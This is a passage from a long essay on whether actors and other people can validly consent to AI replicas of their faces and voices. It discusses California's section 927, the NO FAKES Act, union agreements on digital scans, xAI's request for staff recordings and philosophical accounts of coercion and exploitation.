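In June 2026 more than 900 people in Britain signed an open letter against AI clauses in contracts for child voice actors. *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts for Child Voice Actors* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the Agents of Young Performers Association organised the letter after a major studio refused to remove such a clause. The studio owns an international children's franchise and was making a long-running animated series. The association said a child's voice should not become a "permanent commercial asset" before the child can decide.

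Parents already sign acting contracts for their children, and few people think this is wrong in itself. A seven-year-old cannot negotiate, and she may enjoy the job. A studio might also have an understandable reason to want an AI replica of a child's voice, since children's voices change and a cartoon character's usually doesn't. But the replica can still be performing when the child is thirty, long after the recording job has ended. Her mother can judge whether she will enjoy a week in a studio, but not whether she will want her childhood voice used to sell toys two decades later.

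The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should keep certain choices open for them until they are old enough to decide for themselves. A parent's signature could still cover a replica that is used to finish one series and expires when the performer turns eighteen, unless she renews the licence herself, but it probably could not validly cover a permanent replica.

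The problem extends beyond large studios. The Beijing News (2026) investigated the Chinese trade in faces for AI dramas and found that prices started at 50 yuan and that sellers could list minors.

### Whether a low price spoils consent

Suppose a company offers an actor a single payment of $1,000 for the right to use his avatar in anything, forever. He reads the contract, understands it and signs because his rent is due. Many people would say the company is exploiting him, and some would conclude that he hasn't really consented.

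Alan Wertheimer argues in *Exploitation* (1996) that one person can exploit another, by taking unfair advantage of him, even if the other agrees freely and ends up better off than if they had never met. In an English case from 1903, for example, a tug's captain found a ship in danger and demanded £1,000 for a rope. The ship's captain agreed, and he was surely better off paying than letting the ship sink. The court still cut the payment to £200, because the tug's captain had used the emergency to charge far more than the rescue was worth.

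Under Wertheimer's test, a price is unfair if it departs from roughly what informed buyers and sellers would agree on in a competitive market, where neither side exploits the other's special difficulties. A price can therefore be fair even when the seller is desperate, just as a baker may charge a starving man the usual price for bread.

It would be strange if a low price alone voided consent. The company would then wrong the actor with every video, even a bland one about office safety, as if it had stolen his face, and nobody could validly accept the deal, however much he wanted it. Yeates had few good options, but cancelling his contract because he was poor would have left him on the sofa without the 4,600 euros. A lack of good alternatives does not by itself make agreement involuntary, since a rich patient who must take a drug or die can still agree to it voluntarily.

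A low price can still be a sign of another problem. When someone sells permanent rights for $1,000, the buyer should suspect that the seller missed the word "permanent" and ask what the seller thinks the deal covers. Consent is also more doubtful if the buyer caused the seller's difficulty. Chinese producers who replace actors with AI and then offer them 100 yuan for their faces have collectively helped make that offer attractive, although a single small platform can fairly say that staying out of the market would have changed little.

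It seems that the actor's consent can be valid even though the deal is unfair. One objection to calling the deal unfair is that the company could have made him no offer, so it seems odd to blame it for making one he prefers to nothing. But people who choose to deal with each other take on duties that strangers don't have. The tug's captain, for example, could not defend his price by pointing out that another boat had sailed past without helping.

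Whether $1,000 is unfair is harder to settle. By Wertheimer's test, even 99 yuan might be a fair price for one episode in a market where 300 people offer their faces and producers want ten. Anyone who rejects that result needs another standard, such as a living wage or a share of the avatar's revenue. A single payment isn't always bad for the seller, either. Dai would have kept her 500 yuan even if no producer had used her face, while most of ActID's sellers had earned nothing from producers.

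Unlimited use creates a different problem, because the fee stays the same while the company's earnings and the risk to the actor's reputation both grow. Voica describes a partial remedy, in which Synthesia set aside $1 million of its shares for selected actors whose avatars were popular with customers or had appeared in its marketing. Shares would let an actor benefit from a successful avatar, but they would not protect the actor's reputation if the avatar became popular with a dictator's supporters.

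The sellers' reasons suggest that many would accept a modest fee with better limits. Coy called his contract "decent money for little work" even after seeing the videos, and Lee objected to the scam, not to advertising. A company will probably pay less for an avatar if the seller can reject scripts or withdraw, so it could quote two prices, say $1,000 for any lawful script and $700 with a veto. An actor who saw both offers and chose the $1,000 would give much better evidence that he accepted the risk.

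## California's rule on lawyers and specific terms

In 2024, California passed Assembly Bill 2602, which added section 927 to the state's Labor Code, to help performers who negotiate alone. The law lets them escape some vague contract terms about digital replicas. A company can avoid that result by describing what it will do with the replica, or by negotiating with the performer's lawyer or union. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA co-sponsored the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602* (2024), an analysis for legislators, reports an argument by the bill's author, Ash Kalra, that performers were losing rights to their digital replicas through clauses resembling ordinary copyright or advertising language.

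### The three conditions

Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a provision about a digital replica is unenforceable only if all of these are true:

1. It allows a company to create and use the replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses".
3. The person had neither a lawyer nor a union representing her in the way the section requires. The lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights for her, and she must have signed or initialled clear and conspicuous commercial terms. The union must represent workers who do that job, under a collective agreement that expressly addresses replicas.

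The provision stands if any one of these conditions is not met. It can therefore stand when the description is specific but the actor signed without a lawyer, or when the actor had a lawyer but the description is very vague.

Several summaries of the law wrongly present professional representation as a separate requirement. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to protect digital likeness of performers* (2024) says the performer "must be professionally represented", and Foley & Lardner's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Signs Two AI Bills* describes the law the same way. Even the Assembly committee's analysis states that specific provisions would fail without representation, although the draft it reprints required all the conditions together. An actor who relied on these summaries might wrongly think she could get out of a detailed contract because she had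 no lawyer.

The law covers contracts for "personal or professional services", which include much more than film work. Willkie's *California Enacts 17 AI Bills in 2024* (2024) gives customer-service bots and corporate training videos as examples. But the law may not protect actors who sell their likenesses for stock avatars. A customer who types a script for a $30 video would probably never have hired the actor, so the company can argue that the avatar didn't replace any of the actor's work. Glukhov's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* (2024) raises a similar doubt about a replica that plays the guitar brilliantly when the real performer plays only a little.

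If a performer wins under section 927, the rest of her contract still stands, including any promise of exclusivity. If she agreed to license her replica to nobody else, she could stop the company from using it but still be unable to license it to anyone else. The section sets no fine or damages, so she would need another legal claim to get money, such as one under California's older law against using a person's voice or likeness in advertising without consent. Glukhov expects abuses to go unchecked when performers can't afford to sue.

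### How the bill narrowed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024) was much broader when Kalra introduced it in February. It had lost several protections by the April draft, and the final version added an exception for companies.

| | February 2024 | April 2024 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Replicas that replace work, and AI training on a voice and likeness | Replicas that replace work | Replicas that replace work |
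| Description needed | All proposed uses, clearly defined and detailed | Reasonably specific | Reasonably specific, unless the use fits the original job |
| Terms negotiated by a lawyer | In a standalone agreement | Clear, conspicuous, and separately signed or initialled | Clear, conspicuous, and signed or initialled |
| Reach in time | Retroactive, with written notice to people affected | New performances from January 2025 | New performances from January 2025 |

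All three versions required the conditions to hold together, so there was never a general requirement to have a lawyer for the legislature to drop. The Chamber of Commerce had objected to the retroactive version, and the film studios' trade association asked for wording closer to the actors' union contract. By July, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024), no opponent had written to the committee in time for its hearing.

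Removing AI training from the rule was the largest concession. If a company wants to train a general speech model on a voice actor's recordings, section 927 does not require the contract to describe that use specifically or the actor to have a lawyer, even though training may be harder for her to undo than a replica.

### Two clauses put to the test

Kalra's office gave an example of the kind of clause it wanted to defeat, which allows a company to use a player's real or simulated voice and likeness in all media, for no extra pay, "throughout the universe and in perpetuity". Suppose an actor signs this clause for a day's work on a shampoo advertisement, and a year later the company uses her replica to advertise a car. The company can't enforce the clause, because the replica has replaced a day of filming, the clause describes no particular use, and no lawyer or union represented her.

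But suppose the company uses the replica only to correct a word she mispronounced in the shampoo advertisement. Section 927 excuses the lack of a description if the use is consistent with the contract for the original job and with the "fundamental character" of what she recorded. The same clause is therefore enforceable for the correction but not for the car. *Clone Wars*, a presentation for advertising lawyers (Murphy, 2026), calls this exception narrow and suggests comparing the new use with the type of work, the agreed usage, and the tone and purpose of the footage.

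Now take a clause that reads: "The company may use an AI copy of the actor's voice to narrate its own staff training videos, in English and Spanish, forever, for one payment of $500." She signs it the same afternoon, again without a lawyer. The description is specific, so section 927 doesn't help her. The company didn't have to offer an end date or tell her that she could ask for one.

Most real clauses will fall between these examples. Murphy imagines a toothpaste brand describing how it will use a replica as its mascot. The descriptions range from the mascot riding a giant toothbrush through space and dodging cavity-shaped asteroids to it appearing "in various fictional settings". The law doesn't specify where in that range a description stops being reasonably specific. An actor deciding whether to sign would find it more useful to know what the mascot will sell and whether it will discuss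 politics than the details of the space scene.

As of late 2026, no court seems to have published a decision interpreting section 927. Murphy told lawyers in May that they were working "without precedent". Oetken ruled on the two voice actors' claims against Lovo in 2025, but those claims were brought under other laws and concerned recordings from 2019 and 2020.

### Whether a performer can waive the protection

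Section 927 makes some clauses harder to enforce when the performer had no lawyer, but it doesn't give anyone a right to one. It also doesn't mention waiver. A performer who signs a form stating that she was offered a lawyer and declined still had no lawyer, so a vague clause should still fail.

A company might also ask her to waive section 927 itself. California's Civil Code lets people give up the advantage of a law made solely for their benefit, but not one made for a public reason. The company could argue that this law protects only the performer who signs. She could answer that it also protects other performers, who would lose work if companies could always hire someone willing to accept anything. I find her answer convincing as policy, but the company could cite the drafting history, since the legislature removed the words "contrary to public policy" from the provision and left them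 only in the bill's title.

### New York's version and the federal bill

New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) sets out almost the same test but keeps the stronger wording that a provision that fails it is contrary to public policy and void. A company in New York would find it harder to argue that a performer had waived her protection. Murphy treats New York, California and Illinois as having the same three-part rule.

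New York's clause on lawyers contains an extra "not", so on one literal reading a performer without a lawyer loses her protection just because the terms were clear and she initialled them. Judges would probably give the clause the same meaning as California's law, since that literal reading would make having a lawyer pointless.

The two states also treat older contracts differently. California's law depends on when the company makes the new performance, so it can cover a clause from 2015. New York's law covers contracts made or changed from 2025 onwards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *State Laws Regulating AI in Entertainment Industry* (2025). Adam Coy, the New York actor whose avatar predicted disasters, signed in October 2024, three months too early for the law to cover his contract.

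The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict the terms of a licence without requiring a lawyer. It would give every individual a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). In the version introduced in the Senate in April 2025, an adult's licence must be written and signed, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last at most ten years. A child's licence can last at most five years and ends when the child turns eighteen. The $500 voice licence that would run forever in California would expire after ten years under this bill, even if the actor hadn't asked for a time limit.

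The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026, and Lathrop GPM's *AI Is Rewriting the Rules on Likeness* notes that the full Senate has to consider it next. On 21 November, Galindo (2026) reported in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* that the head of the talent agency CAA was still asking Congress to pass it. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

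### What California learned from prenuptial agreements

California has dealt with lawyers and one-sided contracts for longer in family law. In February 1988 the baseball player Barry Bonds and his fiancée Sun, who had come to the United States from Sweden, signed a prenuptial agreement in Phoenix, the day before their wedding. Each gave up any claim to what the other earned during the marriage. Bonds had lawyers with him at the signing, but Sun did not. His salary later rose into the millions, and when they divorced she argued that she hadn't signed voluntarily.

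The California Supreme Court ruled against her in 2000. The judges treated her lack of a lawyer as one factor among several and accepted the trial court's finding that she had understood the agreement and signed it freely. The legislature responded with stricter rules that took effect in 2002. A court must now treat a prenuptial agreement as involuntary unless the person challenging it had an independent lawyer or waived having one in a separate document after being advised to find one. Someone without a lawyer must also receive a written explanation of the agreement's basic effect and the rights she is giving up, in a language she knows well.

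She must also have at least seven days between first seeing the final agreement and signing it. Since 2020 this has applied even to people with lawyers. A lawyer who first sees the contract on the morning of the wedding can explain it, but with guests already arriving, her client can hardly act on the advice.

The rules are stricter still for support payments after a divorce. A person who gives up such support without an independent lawyer isn't bound by that term, even if they waived their right to one. Even if the person had a lawyer, a court can refuse to enforce the term if it would be unconscionable by the time of the divorce.

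Section 927 is looser on each of these points. It doesn't require the lawyer to be independent, sets no waiting period, and lets a represented actor agree to almost anything. Murphy infers from its wording that an actor with a lawyer can accept a much broader description of uses. Most replica contracts matter less than marriages, which might justify the looser rule, but a perpetual licence over someone's voice can last longer than a marriage.

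### What independent advice changes

There seems to be no study of how lawyers affect replica contracts, so the best evidence comes from other fields. In 2006 Illinois began a pilot in parts of Chicago that required some mortgage applicants to discuss their loan offers with an independent counsellor. Sumit Agarwal, Gene Amromin, Itzhak Ben-David and colleagues studied the results in *The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling* (2014). Applicants with low credit scores had to see a counsellor whichever loan they wanted, and the advice barely changed their choices. Those with better scores had to see one only if they chose a risky loan, and they became 10 to 40 per cent less likely to choose one, mostly to avoid the counselling.

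Section 927 could still help actors even if legal advice rarely changes people's minds. Companies that don't want to pay for lawyers, or wait for them, can write specific clauses instead. If enough of them do, the law will have improved contracts for many actors who never meet a lawyer. Those actors would better understand what they are agreeing to, but the clauses wouldn't improve their pay or the length of their licences.

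Lawyers may achieve more when they take over the negotiation. James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, ran a randomised trial with Massachusetts tenants facing eviction. About two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, against about a third of those who got only limited help. A companion trial in another court found no clear difference. Eviction cases are court disputes rather than contract negotiations, so this is only a hint that an actor would gain more from a lawyer who bargains for her than from one who explains the form.

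### The case for requiring a lawyer, and the objections

An actor can see the terms that are in a contract, but a good lawyer also notices what is missing, such as an end date, a veto over scripts or a duty to delete the replica. The lawyer has also seen what other buyers agreed to, and can demand changes without making the actor look difficult. A specific description helps an actor understand what she is permitting but doesn't help her get better terms, so it seems a mistake to treat a description and a lawyer as substitutes. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) reports that legislators have proposed mandatory legal counsel for replica agreements, which would go further than California has.

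The obvious objection is that a lawyer can use up most of a small fee. Two hours at $400 an hour would take $800 out of $1,000, and Dai Zongqi's 500 yuan would not cover an initial call. Making the company pay for the lawyer helps, but the company will then offer less or hire only actors whose licences are worth the extra expense. A lawyer is easy to justify for a ten-year licence that covers advertising worldwide, but for one narrow use over six months, a plain description and a few questions to check understanding would probably do more good for the money.

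Advice can also turn into a formality. In England, wives who had guaranteed their husbands' business debts later argued that their husbands had pressured them. In 2001 the House of Lords held that a bank could protect itself by getting a solicitor to confirm that he had explained the documents to the wife. The solicitor had to meet her without her husband, but he could also be acting for the husband. His letter was much stronger evidence that the meeting took place than that the wife felt able to refuse. Section 927 is better in one respect, because the lawyer must have negotiated for the actor. But Glukhov points out that the law leaves unclear how involved the lawyer must be, and a single email asking for a higher fee might count.

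Murphy advises companies to consider encouraging an actor to hire a lawyer and perhaps paying for one. A lawyer paid by the company does not necessarily work for it, because California's professional rules forbid lawyers to let whoever pays them interfere with their judgement, and require the client's informed written consent to the arrangement. Repeat business is a greater danger, since a lawyer who gets fifty clients a year from one studio has a reason not to be too troublesome. The studio could remove most of that danger by letting the actor choose any qualified lawyer and paying a fixed fee whether or not the actor signs.

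Even an independent lawyer can't guarantee a good result, as Dan Dewhirst found after consulting lawyers about his Synthesia contract.

### Adults who want to sign

Suppose an experienced actor has read and understood the unlimited clause, wants the money today and doesn't want a lawyer. It seems insulting to tell her that her signature counts only if a lawyer was involved, when she can marry, borrow money or have surgery without one. By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, a rule that turns her away makes the same mistake as the rule that turned away Carol.

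In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could grab him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain and the man knows about it, the passer-by should let him cross. Requiring an actor to hear from a lawyer before signing is like warning the man. If she still wants the deal afterwards, Mill's reasoning gives the state no ground for stopping her.

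Under Section 927, a company can still legally make an actor's replica while she is happy with it, but she can't use a vague clause to give up her right to object later. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a court that refuses to enforce a harsh contract may be declining to help the stronger party take advantage of the weaker one, rather than judging that the weaker party can't run her own life. That is a good answer to the charge that the rule insults the actor. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about money, because a company will pay less for permission she can later withdraw.

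The prenuptial rules offer a sensible compromise. An actor licensing a replica could turn down a lawyer in a separate document, after a plain explanation and several days to think, unless the licence was both unlimited and permanent, in which case she would need one. Some actors who know exactly what they want would be worse off. But a mistake does the most harm in those licences, and the actor can avoid the requirement by agreeing to a narrower licence, which the company would also have a reason to offer.

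### Users of free apps

Section 927 doesn't protect a woman who uploads selfies to a free app to make a talking avatar of herself, because she isn't providing a service and the avatar doesn't replace work she would have done. Giving her a lawyer would also make little sense in most cases. If an app has a million users and a short consultation costs $100, advising all of them would cost $100 million. The app would close or start charging, and for most users the advice would only concern a joke video.

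The rest of the California rule could work for her. A legislature could make any replica clause in an app's terms unenforceable unless it describes the intended uses specifically. "To create, modify and distribute content" would fail, while "to make the videos you request, and for nothing else" would pass. Users would benefit without reading the clause, because a vague one would give the app no permission beyond what they had plainly asked for. A company could still hide a specific but harmful clause in its terms, so it should have to ask separately about uses they wouldn't expect, such as advertising.

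Users could also share a lawyer. A consumer group or a data fiduciary could negotiate standard terms for all of them at a cost of a few cents each, provided it didn't depend on the app company for funding. *SB 1142*, a 2026 bill in the California Legislature, proposed a different protection. It would require AI platforms to give people a way to revoke their consent to a digital replica. That suits a selfie app well, because a user who paid nothing and received nothing for her face has made no bargain that revoking would break. If the app later offers her $50 to put her face in advertisements, she is in much the same position as Coy.

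## Actors' unions and consent when refusal can cost the job

In 2023, after a strike of nearly four months, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won its members the right to a specific description of how a studio will use their digital replicas. An actor working under a union agreement therefore doesn't need her own lawyer to find this out, and California's law on vague replica clauses doesn't apply to contracts under such agreements. But the union did not win a right to refuse a scan and keep the job. If refusing can cost an actor the part, her signature may be weak evidence that she consented freely.

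### An actor asked for a scan

Suppose a studio casts an actor as a police officer and wants a replica of her to fall off a bridge. Under the 2023 agreement, the studio must tell her at least 48 hours before it scans her, or when it hires her if the scan is less than 48 hours away. It must give her a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica will do, and she must sign or initial that part of the contract separately. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, written for members after the deal, explains that a paragraph in bold type is not enough without the separate signature. Producers had previously surprised actors with scans on set and put the permission in the fine print.

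Her consent covers only the fall, so the studio has to ask her again if it wants to use the replica in a sequel or for something different in the same film. A television producer can ask about several episodes at once, but must name each one and describe what the replica will do in it. If a crowd scene would have given an extra a week's work, the producer also can't scan her on Monday and use her replica for the remaining days.

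A studio needs no new consent to alter an actor's performance digitally within the limits of how the scene was "scripted, performed and/or recorded", for example to correct a fluffed line. But scripts change after filming, and under the 2023 deal a studio might have justified an alteration by pointing to a later draft in which her character, a police officer, confesses to the murder. Under the agreement that replaced that deal in July 2026, only a script that the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene counts.

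### What else changed in 2026

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the new terms. Studios can now build a replica of an actor from a film's own footage, without a scan, and the agreement gives actors the same rights over these replicas as over scanned ones. A studio that uses a replica an actor already owns must pay the actor at least the minimum rate for a day's acting, plus residuals, which are payments for the reuse of a film or programme.

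The 2023 agreement let studios use a replica to dub an actor into another language without her consent. Studios will need her consent for productions that start filming in or after July 2027, but they could still dub earlier productions without it.

Studios also can't use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Under the 2023 deal, they could keep using one to the extent the actor had already agreed. A studio might then have finished a film with an actor's replica while she was on strike, which would have made her strike much less costly for the studio.

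A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for the actor's protections unless the buyer accepts the same duties in writing and the union is satisfied that the buyer can meet its financial obligations. The people who confided in Character.AI's chatbots had no union to check the company's buyer.

Finally, a studio must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone. This should discourage studios from scanning a whole cast in case the replicas turn out to be useful. But the studio doesn't have to volunteer its reason when it hires an actor, so an actor who doesn't know about the rule may never learn the reason. This omission is odd, because whether the studio wants her replica for one dangerous stunt or to save money on reshoots could easily affect her decision, and telling her would take one sentence.

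### What the union did not get

A producer can refuse to hire someone who won't be scanned, according to SAG-AFTRA's FAQ ("The short answer is yes") and its 2024 bulletin for members, *Artificial Intelligence and Consent*. The union points out that producers could already make scanning a condition of employment but were less open about it. An actor now learns of the condition in time to decide whether she wants the job, so she understands the deal better, but she still loses the job if she refuses.

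Actors have even less control over AI training. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA told members that it could not get a ban on training with their performances or a requirement for their consent. The 2026 agreement requires a studio to notify the union if it licenses performances to train a generative AI system, and to discuss the licence if the union asks. The studio does not have to tell the actors, and they cannot keep their own performances out. The duty applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and the system is commercially available to the public, so a studio that trains its own model on its own films does not have to notify anyone under this clause.

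Synthetic performers are AI-generated characters who look human but resemble no identifiable actor, so studios need nobody's permission to use them. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* quotes the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, as saying that they differ very little in capability from replicas of real actors. In his view, the main difference is that a replica comes with consent and pay for the actor. Studios therefore have a reason to prefer a synthetic performer whenever an actor refuses consent or asks for more money.

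The 2026 agreement tries to limit this. Studios state that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with an actor or her replica. They must notify the union and bargain, and an arbitrator can award damages greater than an actor's pay for the part. "Significant additional value" is vague, and studios will presumably argue about whether a lower budget meets it. RedShark News points out that the union has given up the right to strike over AI until the agreement ends in 2030. If arbitrators read the phrase in the studios' favor, actors would have to wait until then to strike over it.

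The agreement barely covers microdramas, which have some of the cheapest deals to use people's faces. If a major studio starts making microdramas regularly, SAG-AFTRA can ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, the union can publish recommendations for actors who are negotiating alone.

### Video games, advertising and British television

SAG-AFTRA has won similar rules for video games and commercials. Video game performers approved a contract in July 2025, after an 11-month strike that was largely over AI. The contract won 95% of the vote, according to the Associated Press' *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (2025). It requires consent for replicas and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so that a company cannot generate new material with their voices. The union's 2025 contracts for commercials also include rules on consent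 and pay for replicas.

In December 2025, the British performers' union Equity asked members whether they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set until they had AI protections, and 99.6% of those who voted said yes. Screen Daily reports that the 7,746 eligible voters were actors, stunt performers and dancers who had worked since 2021 under Equity's agreements with Pact, the trade body for most British film and television producers. The vote only tested opinion. IBC explains that Equity would have needed a statutory ballot before members could legally take industrial action.

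The two sides reached a deal in November 2026. Producers would have to get permission for each project, replacing what Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) calls "blanket consent". They also could not use a replica during a strike if that use requires consent. According to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian, performers would also be paid when producers use their replicas. Equity had also asked for informed consent to AI training, but told members the offer contained no explicit protection against such training. The union recommended a yes vote in a ballot that closed on 30 November. If members approved it, the agreement would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

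### xAI's request to its own staff

Workers without a union can face a similar request with none of these rules. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had asked staff who train its chatbot, Grok, for videos of themselves talking with colleagues, to help the AI learn about faces and expressions. The consent form gave xAI perpetual rights to the recordings and let it use the workers' likenesses in commercial products and their promotion, but stated that xAI would not create a digital version of the person. Some workers were uneasy, and some declined.

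The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the material had also helped train xAI's animated companions, including a flirtatious character called Ani. According to the Journal, managers told workers who objected that providing the recordings was part of the job. Even if nobody was punished for declining, a worker told this would reasonably expect refusal to count against her, so it is hard to call her choice free.

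The actor who plays the police officer in the thriller knows which stunt her replica will perform, and she can take a complaint to her union instead of confronting her employer alone. An xAI worker who signed that form could not know which products her face might help to build or promote, and the permission would outlast her employment.

European regulators would probably reject consent from an actor who could lose the job by refusing. In its 2020 guidelines on the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators, calls employers' reliance on consent "problematic" because employees are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing some harm. In 2019 the Greek regulator fined a PwC company €150,000, partly for relying on its employees' consent when it should have used another legal ground.

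The Board does not rule out consent at work. In its example, a film crew plans to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks everyone who sits there whether they are willing to appear in the background. Those who aren't get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. Employees who agree can consent freely because refusing would have almost no consequences for them. xAI could have done much the same by offering workers who declined a different task at the same pay and keeping their refusals out of performance reviews.

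Illinois has one of the strictest US laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Companies must get a written release before collecting this data, but the statute's definition of a release includes one that an employee signs as a condition of employment. That pressure makes European regulators doubt a worker's consent, but it doesn't invalidate the release in Illinois.

### When a job offer becomes a threat

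When a producer tells an actor to be scanned or lose the job, it sounds like a threat, but the producer can reply that every job has conditions and that nobody has to take this one. Philosophers have worked hard to distinguish threats from offers because a threat usually invalidates agreement, while an attractive offer usually doesn't.

In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, roughly how things would go if nobody made the proposal. A mugger who demands a wallet makes a threat, because a victim who refuses ends up worse off than if they had never met. If a neighbour proposes to pay a teenager $20 to mow the lawn, that is an offer, because the teenager can refuse and be no worse off than before.

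The right baseline is not always obvious. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one evening promises to skip the next beating if the slave does him a favour. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one may be whichever the person on the receiving end would prefer. The slave would prefer the second, so on this view the owner has threatened him.

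Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave a person worse off than she has a right to be. The threat undermines her agreement only if she also has no reasonable alternative to giving in. On this view, a film star who could quickly find another part may have received a wrongful threat without being coerced by it.

Under either view, the studio in the thriller example seems to make an offer if it mentions the scan before casting anyone. The actor doesn't have the part yet and has no right to it. If she refuses, the studio hires someone else and she goes back to auditioning. That can be a serious loss for her, as it can be for the actor who needs the rent and sells an avatar on his own, but the studio has taken nothing that was hers.

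xAI's workers already had their jobs. A worker who had spent a year correcting Grok's answers could expect to spend the next month doing the same. If she would lose her job by refusing to be recorded, the company would leave her worse off than if it had never asked. That makes the request a threat if we compare it with what she could expect to happen.

On Wertheimer's view, we also have to know whether she had a right to keep the job without being recorded. She may not have had a legal right, since employers in nearly every American state can dismiss people for almost any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. But her moral claim could be stronger, because xAI hired her to improve a chatbot and she was presumably doing that well enough for the company to keep her on.

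xAI was asking tutors for a perpetual licence over their faces, which an employer doesn't normally get by paying a salary, and was using its control over the salary to get it. Few of us would say that a company coerces a tutor by moving her from written answers to spoken ones, but that duty ends when she leaves the job, whereas the licence continues even if she goes to work for a competitor. If workers really faced dismissal for refusing, and could not easily find other work, their consent looks nominal.

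An actor can be left with little choice but to consent to AI use if the studio raises it late. An American appeals court considered a similar situation in 1902. Some fishermen had signed on in San Francisco for a season of salmon fishing, but when they reached Alaska, they refused to work unless the company paid them more. The company agreed because it could not find another crew in time. The court refused to enforce the promise because the men had offered nothing beyond the work they already owed, and had waited until the company had little choice.

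A studio that casts an actor in March and asks to scan her in May acts somewhat like those fishermen. She may have turned down other parts, and she knows that other studios will hear if she gets a reputation for being difficult. The 48-hour rule gives her time to think and to call the union or her agent, which is much better than being asked without warning on set. But the 48 hours are counted back from the scan, so the studio may first mention it weeks after she has accepted the part. A rule that the studio must raise any planned scan before she accepts would give her a better chance to refuse.

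### How bargaining changes the baseline

One might object that Wertheimer's view makes whether an actor was threatened depend on what she had a right to, and people disagree about that. A collective agreement can settle some of the disagreement by giving her definite entitlements.

SAG-AFTRA says in its FAQ that a producer legally owns the material it creates from an actor's work, including a replica, and that the actor's right to consent is an exception the union won by bargaining. Suppose a studio tells an actor that it will put her replica in a sequel and will pay her $500 if she signs a release. Before 2023, it might have added that an old clause about her "simulated likeness" already allowed this. The union thought such clauses were void, but no arbitrator had decided the point. If the studio was right, an actor who refused would still appear in the sequel and would lose the $500. Under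 the agreement, refusing keeps her out of the sequel, so her consent to the same offer means much more.

This matters even more in Britain, where the law gives people no general right to their own image, as a government report cited by EconoTimes confirmed. A British actor whose contract has no clause about replicas may have little protection. Equity's agreement would give actors an entitlement that is missing from the law.

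Bargaining also affects what will happen if people refuse. Producers can easily replace a single actor who won't be scanned, but about 5,800 were prepared to refuse together. Their joint refusal was also a threat in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't have left producers worse off than they had a right to be, because producers have no general right to scan anybody. The exception would be an actor who had already signed a contract that included a scan, which is one reason British law makes unions hold a formal ballot before members break their contracts.

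SAG-AFTRA has not won the actor a right to be considered for the part without being scanned, and it isn't obvious that she should have one in every case. If the thriller needs a digital double for the fall, requiring a scan is like requiring an actor in a western to ride a horse. Refusing her the part because she won't supply a replica that the film doesn't need is much harder to defend. A union could bargain for a rule that lets producers require a scan only when the role calls for it. The rule about business reasons is a step toward this, but a reason such as "to keep reshoots cheap" might satisfy it, and the producer can still hire someone else.

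### Whom a union speaks for

A union has bargaining power because it acts for everybody, so it also binds people who disagree with it. SAG-AFTRA reported in its *Summer 2026* (2026) magazine that 91.42% of returned ballots favoured the 2026 agreement. Martin Cid Magazine puts turnout at 19.25%, so about 18% of eligible members voted yes. That share was higher in 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported turnout of just over 38%, and much higher in Equity's vote on scanning.

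| Vote | In favour | Turnout | Yes votes as a share of eligible members |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA agreement, 2023 | Almost 80% | Just over 38% | About 30% |
| Equity vote on refusing scans, 2025 | 99.6% | 75.1% | About 75% |
| SAG-AFTRA agreement, 2026 | 91.42% | 19.25% | About 18% |

The low turnout in 2026 doesn't show that most members opposed the deal. In *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, Dalton (2026) notes that everyone expected the deal to pass and that a strike never looked likely. Members who dislike a deal also have a stronger reason to vote than members who are content with it. Still, a member who ignored a ballot she thought was a formality shouldn't be counted as a supporter.

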